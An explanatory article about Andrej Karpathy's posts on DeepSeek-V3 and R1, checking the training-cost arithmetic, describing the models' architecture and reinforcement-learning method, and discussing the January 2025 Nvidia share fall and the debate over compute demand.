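# Andrej Karpathy on DeepSeek, training efficiency and open-weight models

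## DeepSeek-V3 and Karpathy's post of 26 December 2024

In December 2024 and January 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a few short posts on X, the social network, about two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first post was about DeepSeek-V3, which appeared to match the best American models after a remarkably cheap training run. The later ones were about DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Other people soon drew conclusions from these posts that Karpathy had not drawn.

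Karpathy earned his PhD at Stanford, where he designed and taught the university's first deep learning course. Enrolment grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017, according to his website. He was a founding member of OpenAI, led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, and returned to OpenAI for about a year in 2023. He then left to start an education company, Eureka Labs (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*). So he was not working for a frontier model developer when he wrote about DeepSeek. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

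DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023. Liang had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and High-Flyer owned DeepSeek and paid for its research. The fund also gave DeepSeek a head start in hardware. By 2021 Liang was buying Nvidia's AI chips in bulk, and he reportedly had 10,000 of them before the United States restricted their sale to China.

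A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters according to a reward. All these stages run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers compare training runs in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and call the amount of calculation "compute".

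A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, and DeepSeek kept V3's data private. People often call such models "open source", as DeepSeek does, although the weights alone are not enough to repeat the training. DeepSeek compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had closed weights, so customers could use them only through a company's servers.

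### The post

DeepSeek uploaded V3's weights on 25 December 2024 without explanation and published a technical report the next day. Karpathy posted within hours. He opened with the budget, which he treated as a joke: 2,048 GPUs for two months, or $6 million, for a frontier-grade model with open weights. (A frontier model is one about as capable as the best of its time.)

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, quoted the next paragraph of Karpathy's post. Karpathy wrote that this level of capability "is supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", and that companies were then building clusters of around 100,000. He compared V3 with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, which had used 30.8 million GPU-hours. V3 "looks to be a stronger model at only 2.8M GPU-hours", he wrote, which he put at about 11 times less compute.

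Karpathy wrote that if V3 also passed "vibe checks", meaning users' informal trials of a model, it would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints". He noted that rankings from the LLM arena, where people vote between two models' answers, were still coming in, and that his own few quick tests had gone well. His praise was therefore provisional, and "frontier-grade" in his first line was slightly stronger than his evidence supported.

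He also said that frontier models still needed large GPU clusters. This was consistent with his earlier remarks. In May 2024, in a remark that Willison also recorded, Karpathy recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known how to use a computer ten times bigger, but said that he would now know exactly what to do with it and would then ask for more.

### Checking the numbers

The budget figures come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 1,361 hours (about 57 days) on each of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

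Karpathy's cluster comparison also holds up. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose later versions cover Llama 3.1 405B (the model Karpathy meant), lists its training run at about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and 30.84 million GPU-hours, or roughly 80 days if every GPU ran throughout. DeepSeek therefore used about one-eighth as many GPUs, a ratio that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also gives, and ran them for a shorter time. Together, these differences account for the factor of 11 in GPU-hours.

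But GPU-hours measure chip time, and the chips were different. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Is it right, then, to speak of 11 times less *compute*? One can check with the standard approximation, set out for example in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. The 6 arises because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token, so N counts only the parameters active for a single token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are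 active. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Active parameters (N) | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens (D) | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.01 |
| Operations (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11.1 |
| Operations per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |

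The table supports Karpathy's factor of 11 and shows that almost all of it came from DeepSeek using less calculation per token. The two companies trained on nearly the same number of tokens. They also got nearly the same amount of calculation out of each chip per hour, though this comparison is rough because the formula leaves out some of the work.

This makes V3 look less mysterious. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) similarly concluded, by a different method, that V3's architecture "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws", the formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute. Using formulas that had not been fitted to DeepSeek, the paper predicted a training run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate was only about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computation.

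The arithmetic also shows that the ratio depends on which model DeepSeek-V3 is compared with. Meta had chosen a dense design, which uses a lot of compute per token, and the ratio would have been smaller against another mixture-of-experts model. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could do the sum for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because neither company had published its model's size. The arithmetic does support Karpathy's "no" about large clusters, since a lab with Meta's 16,000 chips could adopt DeepSeek's design and put 11 times as much compute into it.

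### How V3 gets by with less calculation

The hard part is to use a tenth of the calculation per token without getting a worse model. DeepSeek's main tool was the mixture of experts. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. V3 has 61 layers, and in 58 of them DeepSeek replaced the single large feed-forward network with 257 small ones, the experts. One of these is a shared expert that works on every token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains its role as capturing general patterns. The other 256 are routed experts, of which each token uses eight. For one token in one layer, the procedure goes like this:

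1. The layer receives a vector u, a list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token in its context.
2. A router compares u with a learned vector e for each routed expert and computes a score between 0 and 1, s = sigmoid(u · e). A high score means a good match.
3. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 248.
4. The shared expert and the eight selected ones process u. The layer weights each selected expert's output by its score, divided by the sum of the eight scores, and adds everything to u.

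The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give each expert about 44 million parameters (three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048). The experts in all 58 layers hold about 656 billion, nearly the entire model, but the nine that process a token in each layer add up to only 23 billion across those layers. V3 can therefore store a great deal in its parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each token.

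Such models have a known failure mode. If the router favours a few experts early on, those experts get most of the training and become more attractive still, while the chips that host the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that counts only in step 3. After every training step the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises that of underloaded ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, the switch from penalty to bias raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, though general knowledge slipped from 68.3 to 67.2. (DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty in V3 itself, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.)

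The second technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the model cheaper to run. When a model generates text, it uses information from every earlier token. To avoid recomputing this information, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key (for judging relevance) and a value (the content to pass on). With V3's 128 attention heads and 128 numbers per head, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses them into a single list of 512, from which learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values, and adds 64 numbers that encode position. The total is 576, which reduces the memory needed for this storage 57-fold. The reduction matters most for long texts and for a company serving many users at once. Willison noted that DeepSeek planned to charge $1.10 per million output tokens from February 2025, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

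Third, DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, where 16 bits had been normal. Shorter numbers take less memory, and in theory the chips handle them twice as fast. But 8 bits can express only 256 different values. Software therefore scales a whole table of numbers to fit the available range, so one unusually large entry can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

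The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. To reduce these errors, the engineers had the chip move its running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nobody had validated 8-bit training on such a large model before.

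The last set of techniques reduces the delay caused by splitting a model over many chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens must constantly be sent to their experts and back. Data moves at 160 gigabytes per second within a server but only 50 between servers. Without further changes, communication would have taken about as long as calculation, leaving the chips waiting roughly half the time. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the chain of chips from both ends and pairs the prediction phase of one batch with the correction phase of another. The chips calculate on one batch while the other's data is in transit. This reserves 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing traffic, but it hides nearly all of the delay.

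DeepSeek-V3 and Llama did equal amounts of calculation per GPU-hour, so the comparison shows no saving from the 8-bit arithmetic and the overlap. But these techniques probably explain why the amounts were equal. Without them, a mixture of experts on chips with slow links ought to have done much less calculation per hour than a dense model on H100s.

### Was it frontier-grade?

None of this would have impressed Karpathy if V3 had been a mediocre model. DeepSeek's own results, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, put it in the company of the two closed models, with an uneven profile:

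| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

The benchmark results support Karpathy's narrower claim, that V3 looked stronger than Llama 3 405B, well. V3 scored 59.1 to Llama's 51.1 on the science questions and 42.0 to 24.5 on software repair. V3 also led on most tests when the two models were compared before fine-tuning, though Llama scored higher on some reading comprehension tests.

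Karpathy presumably wanted vibe checks because a developer's own table is weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected the first outside reports within days in *DeepSeek v3*. On one user's private coding and machine-learning benchmark, V3 scored about the same as GPT-4o and below Sonnet. Another user ran about 10,000 short prompts with exact instructions, such as to avoid certain words or end in a certain format. V3 followed the instructions 51.7% of the time, GPT-4o 52% and Sonnet 64.9%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller Meta model than the one in Karpathy's comparison, scored 59%.

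V3's weakest benchmark result was 22nd place on AidanBench, which tests whether a model can keep producing coherent answers that differ from one another. Several users also reported that V3 repeated itself and sometimes got stuck in endless loops. Mowshowitz suspected that this habit could even raise V3's scores on standard benchmarks, which reward one right answer rather than variety. But one programmer saw V3 solve a task in a single attempt after Sonnet had failed it. After more testing, the programmer judged Sonnet smarter than V3, "but not by much", and V3 better than GPT-4o. V3's early arena results were also strong.

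These were small tests by individuals, and some were only impressions, but they mostly agreed. Mowshowitz reasonably concluded that V3 was plausibly on the level of GPT-4o but not as good as Sonnet. By that assessment, "frontier-grade" was fair, if a little generous, as long as reasoning models are excluded. OpenAI had already released o1, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers, and DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics results only among models that do not work this way. DeepSeek was also developing its own reasoning model, R1, and had used answers from an early version to fine-tune V3.

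## The market fall of January 2025 and the dispute over cost and compute

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and for a week Wall Street barely reacted. Over the following weekend the company's free chat app, which let anyone try the new model, rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which wiped out $589 billion of its market value. No company had ever lost so much in a day on the US stock market, according to a Bloomberg report that The Edge Singapore reprinted. Nvidia also held the previous record, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024.

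Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, gave the usual explanation for the market fall. DeepSeek's models seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost, and GPUs were one of the largest costs of building such models, so investors began to doubt that technology companies would need as many GPUs. Some of the coverage exaggerated the saving. Kahn wrote that R1 could run on a laptop, but R1, like V3, has 671 billion parameters. Only the much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs could.

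The cost figure was also a month old, since DeepSeek had published it with V3. On the day of the fall, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that many of the revelations behind the "meltdown", including the training cost, dated from Christmas.

Because of this delay, Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* rejected the usual explanation. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia, and a week was a long time for Wall Street to take to react to a public release. The delay is a good reason to doubt that investors were responding to new technical information. But DeepSeek could still have caused the fall, because its app had made the company famous over the weekend. Shares in TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell 12% the same day, and shares in Nvidia's rival AMD fell 6%.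 These falls look more like a general worry about demand for AI chips than a problem at one company.

### "Never bet against compute"

Karpathy posted about DeepSeek again at around this time. The post dates from 28 January at the latest, because Fast Company quoted it that day in an article by Mark Sullivan, *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption*. "I would never bet against compute as the upper bound for achievable intelligence", Karpathy wrote, adding that he meant in the long run. He was thinking of more than a single final training run. Compute also powers the "innovation/experimentation engine that silently underlies all the algorithmic innovations". (The other half of the post was about how models learn.)

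By then his V3 post was already circulating as evidence that large models might not need enormous GPU clusters. An article on the website Geopolitechs, which asked whether V3 had weakened the American lead in computing power, paraphrased his praise for research under resource constraints and said that it had set off discussions about whether such clusters were necessary. The paraphrase left out Karpathy's statement in the same post that they were, although the article went on to predict that demand for compute would rise.

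Sullivan used the January post for the opposite purpose. He wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have "collapsed" the assumption of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that massive computing power was the only route to human-level AI. He added that not everybody agreed, "particularly in OpenAI circles", and quoted Karpathy, "one of the original founders of OpenAI", followed by Altman. This is misleading about Karpathy's position, since he had left OpenAI about a year earlier and was running an education company. Altman was raising money for data centres and had an obvious reason to say that compute still mattered.

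Readers of the first article could therefore take Karpathy's views as evidence against big clusters, while readers of the second could think he was defending OpenAI's spending. This raises the question of whether he had changed his mind in between.

The V3 post was about how good a model DeepSeek had got out of a given amount of compute, while the January post was about how good a model anyone could get if they kept adding compute. A hypothetical example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shows how the two are related. In it, a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. If training then becomes twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million, but a company that still has $100 million can train a model better than either.

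The posts would conflict if DeepSeek's methods stopped working in larger runs, or if models stopped improving with more compute. Nothing about V3 suggested either, since its architecture followed the known scaling laws. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made much the same argument in a podcast that Kahn quoted. He said that even if a developer can build a powerful model on fewer chips, everyone would still prefer more compute for training, experiments and sampling many answers from a model.

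Karpathy's claim of a ceiling "in the long run" is also weaker than it sounds, because his post gave no date or amount. One could agree with it completely and still think that Nvidia, worth about $3 trillion before the fall, was overpriced.

### What the $5.6 million left out

The main complaint about DeepSeek's cost figure was that it left out the experiments behind new algorithms, which Karpathy mentioned in the second half of his remark. DeepSeek had stated in the V3 report that its $5.576 million excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is a trial run in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.) One such experiment tested V3's new method for balancing its experts. Most people who repeated the figure did not mention the exclusion.

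Dean Ball, a policy analyst, put the point in economic terms in a post that month. The $5 million was almost surely V3's marginal cost, he wrote, the extra cost of one more model for a company that already has a cluster and a staff. He gave no total. Others did, with very different results:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V3 report | $5.576 million | The final training run, at $2 per GPU-hour |
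| Interconnects | 2 to 4 times the reported compute | Pretraining experiments for V3 |
| Interconnects | About $500 million a year | Running the whole company |
| Patel and colleagues | $1.6 billion, plus $944 million | Buying all the servers, plus operating them |

The two middle rows come from *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models at the institute Ai2. He bases his estimate for experiments on laboratories' normal practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs, usually on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and training at full size only when they expect success. Lambert's team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, 2 to 4 times the reported compute would cost $11 million to $22 million.

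Lambert's annual estimate is rougher. He reasoned that DeepSeek's chips had probably cost over $1 billion at $30,000 each, which implies at least 33,000 chips, and that compute alone must therefore cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Electricity for a cluster of 10,000 or more GPUs would add over $10 million, and so would salaries, given that the V3 report listed 139 technical authors. Lambert acknowledged that he didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips and knew little about business costs in China. He thought the total could easily pass $1 billion in the United States.

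The largest estimate, $1.6 billion, is from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs and used them for trading as well as AI. The count included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, which are less suited to training, and DeepSeek had many more of those on order. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 gives $32,000 per GPU, an ordinary price, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the chip count. SemiAnalysis did not publish its evidence for that count.

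The figure of 50,000 also appeared elsewhere, often garbled. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Thompson guessed that Wang was misremembering a post by SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, that mentioned 50,000 "Hopper GPUs". Hopper includes the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it. All three were probably repeating one estimate. Assuming the figure was right, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as Elon Musk's company xAI had in Colossus, its cluster in Tennessee. He expected export controls to widen the gap greatly in the next generation of clusters.

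Some people went further and suspected that DeepSeek had lied about the training run. Thompson thought the burden of proof was on them, and the arithmetic supports him. He calculated that V3 needed 333 billion operations per token, more than the standard approximation gives, or 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations over 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could in theory perform 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the job would take about 0.7 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported four times as many. Since no real run gets close to full speed, the claim is believable without hidden chips. Thompson also argued that DeepSeek's elaborate workarounds for slow links between chips would have made no sense if it had been training on H100s.

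In September 2025 DeepSeek also disclosed R1's cost, in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the R1 paper that appeared in Nature. R1 cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek used 512 H800s. At V3's rental price, $294,000 buys about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on all 512 chips.

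If DeepSeek's accounts are accurate, this figure settles one disagreement from January. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because the number would reveal how many GPUs it had. Amodei had guessed that R1 was "probably very cheap" to produce once V3 existed, and an extra 5% fits that guess. But the figure again covers only the cost of training, not the research that led to it. *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal* (2025) reported that DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work.

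The critics were right that nobody could build DeepSeek for $5.6 million, but their objection weakens Karpathy's comparison of GPU-hours for V3 and Llama 3 405B much less. Both figures cover a training run and leave out failed experiments. His opening joke about the budget was easier to misuse, because readers could compare $6 million for one run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

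### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei raised a different objection in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January. He accepted DeepSeek's figure but argued that V3's low cost was about what one should have expected at the end of 2024. He also called V3 "the real innovation" of DeepSeek's two models and praised its engineering.

His argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year, through better algorithms and hardware.
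2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". A model of equal quality should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was not of equal quality. Amodei put it behind by a factor of 2, meaning that Sonnet's quality was worth about twice the training compute. He considered this generous to DeepSeek.
4. Multiplying the two factors, a model like V3 should cost up to 8 times less than Sonnet. Its actual cost was therefore "on-trend at best".

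A cost of $5.6 million for V3 would exactly match the predicted eightfold decline if Sonnet cost $45 million. Amodei's factor of 8 is slightly high, though, because he measured the time from Sonnet's training to the date of his essay. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and he put the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. Over t months, a fourfold annual decline reduces costs by a factor of 4^(t/12), which is 2.2 for 7 months and 3.2 for 10. Doubling these for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million. That is still "a few" tens of millions, so his conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

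The weakest part of Amodei's calculation is the factor of 4, which he introduced as a guess. The published figure he cited, from a 2020 paper by his team, was 1.68 a year for algorithmic progress alone. At that rate, the calculation predicts a factor of only about 3, and V3 looks well ahead of the trend. But 1.68 excludes gains from better hardware, and progress had probably accelerated since 2020. Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of a fourfold annual gain from algorithms alone, and noted that GPT-4o, the model people usually compared with V3, was already seven months old.

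Amodei was not a neutral judge. DeepSeek was a competitor, the model he compared with DeepSeek's was his own company's, and only Anthropic knew exactly what it had cost. He was also campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the essay's stated purpose was to show that DeepSeek had not undermined the case for them. Outside evidence supports him at least on the quality gap, since Sonnet beat V3 at software repair in DeepSeek's own table and most early users preferred Sonnet.

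His argument also explains why Karpathy's factor of 11 looked so large. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of less than 2 in five months, so V3 was far ahead of the trend when compared with Llama. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training run would have cost about $62 million, probably more than Sonnet's, even though Llama was the weaker model. Karpathy could compare V3 with Llama because Meta published its numbers, but Llama was unusually expensive to train. The closed laboratories had already become more efficient but had not said so publicly.

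### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Even if the critics of the panic were wrong and DeepSeek had made AI ten times cheaper overnight, Nvidia would not necessarily sell fewer chips. On the day of the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed that when technology made the use of a resource more efficient, total consumption of it tended to rise.

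Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call elasticity. If AI becomes k times cheaper because each task needs k times less computation, and use grows by a factor of k^ε, where ε is the elasticity, then total computation changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). The paradox therefore holds when the elasticity is above 1. With k = 10 and an elasticity of 1.3, use grows 20-fold and the world needs twice as many chips. With an elasticity of 0.7, use grows only 5-fold and the world needs half as many.

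In January 2025, nobody knew how much demand for AI would grow as prices fell. Kahn expected it to grow a lot, because price had kept many companies from using AI, especially reasoning models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, noted in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* (2025) that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Customers who switched would have to use about 27 times as many tokens to spend as much as before. Ng thought that demand for intelligence had "practically no ceiling" over the long term, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether DeepSeek's methods would reduce the demand for compute.

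On training, though, Amodei had the better argument. Developers want the best model they can afford, rather than a model of fixed quality at the lowest price, so they put whatever they save into a larger run. He expected American companies to adopt the same efficiencies and go on spending billions, and he called Nvidia's fall "baffling". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that the market had misunderstood. He stressed that post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, would still need a great deal of computing power, Fortune (2025) reported in February.

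These men all had a commercial interest in demand for computation, since Microsoft rents out computing power and Huang's company sells the chips. More importantly, total demand can grow while one supplier's share of it shrinks. Thompson thought DeepSeek had shown that careful optimisation on weaker chips was a real alternative to buying ever more Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's lead was also greatest in linking many GPUs together for training, so a company that only runs a finished model may do well enough with chips from AMD or Groq, or with those Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia could still grow with a smaller share of a larger market, as Kahn noted, but the Jevons paradox doesn't guarantee it.

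On 31 January Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's models had already pushed up the price of H100s and H200s, Nvidia's main chips for AI. They considered the Jevons paradox "overhyped", but closer to reality than the idea that the world had too many GPUs. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence, but the sellers of Nvidia shares had feared a fall, not a rise.

The large buyers did not cut back either. In September 2025, a few days after DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a partnership to build AI infrastructure, which *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal* called a significant escalation in investment. This fits Amodei's account at least as well as Nadella's, since OpenAI wanted the capacity to build what it called "superintelligence". It is also hard to say how much DeepSeek contributed to any of this. According to the Jevons argument, cheaper AI increases demand,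 but nobody can observe how much companies would have spent if AI had stayed expensive.

Karpathy later invoked the paradox himself, but about software rather than chips. In a June 2026 post about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, recorded by Willison (2026), he wrote that he felt "my own demand for software growing substantially" as working software became easy to get. This was one enthusiast's impression, and he had joined Anthropic the month before, but it describes how the paradox would work for a single user.

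## DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning learned by trial and error

In the second half of his January post, Karpathy divided learning, "in both children and in deep learning", into two types. One is imitation, which covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The other is trial and error, or reinforcement learning (RL). His favourite example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to copy expert players and then improved by playing to win. Karpathy called trial and error "significantly more powerful" than imitation and credited it with almost every shocking result in deep learning.

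He thought R1 was another such result. In its chain of thought, R1 re-examines its assumptions, backtracks and tries other approaches. Karpathy called these habits emergent, and argued that a model could never have learned them by imitation, because its cognition differs from a human's and the people who write training examples would not know which strategies work for it. The model has to discover which ones lead to right answers.

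The podcaster Lex Fridman read this half of the post aloud to Nathan Lambert and Dylan Patel, who had both estimated DeepSeek's costs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Lambert accepted the analogy and extended it to AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which used no human games and became far stronger. But he said reasoning models had not yet produced an equivalent of "move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee and no expert had expected. He guessed it would be a scientific discovery. Patel expected it in computer use or robotics, where a model can practise endlessly and software can check whether it succeeded. He pointed out that this kind of training works only on tasks with checkable results.

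DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is only partly comparable to AlphaZero. AlphaZero started from random play, while R1-Zero started from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3. The "zero" refers to the absence of supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. In Karpathy's terms, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo, because both learned first by imitation and then by trial and error.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

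DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which repeats a short cycle:

1. The system takes a question with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics, programming or logic. A template asks the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. The model writes 16 different answers of up to 32,768 tokens each.
3. A program scores them by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. A format reward of equal weight checks that the reasoning is between the right tags. Nothing judges the quality of the reasoning.
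4. The system converts each answer's reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and adds a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

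Suppose the model writes only four answers and gets one right, with the format correct in all of them. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. In general, if a fraction p of the answers is correct, the advantages are √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. For groups of 16 this gives:

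| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the accuracy reward. If the model solves a question once in 100 attempts on average, about 15% of groups will contain at least one success. If it solves the question once in 1,000 attempts, under 2% will. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Lambert told Fridman that this was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because "even very bad models get it right sometimes". Researchers had used a small amount of such training to raise the school mathematics scores of models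 about 600 times smaller than DeepSeek's.

Karpathy also wrote in his post that anyone who has a model generate training data and then filters it is doing a crude form of RL, in which the filter acts as an advantage of 0 or 1. This is correct. In the example, if DeepSeek had kept only the one right answer out of four and fine-tuned the model on it, the advantages would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0 instead of +1.73 and three times −0.58. Both methods make the right answer more likely. The filter is cruder because it ignores the wrong answers and gives a success on a hard question no more weight than one on an easy question. It also usually runs once, whereas RL keeps drawing new answers from the improved model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the same comparison in reverse, calling RL "a kind of synthetic data generation" that uses compute to find good data.

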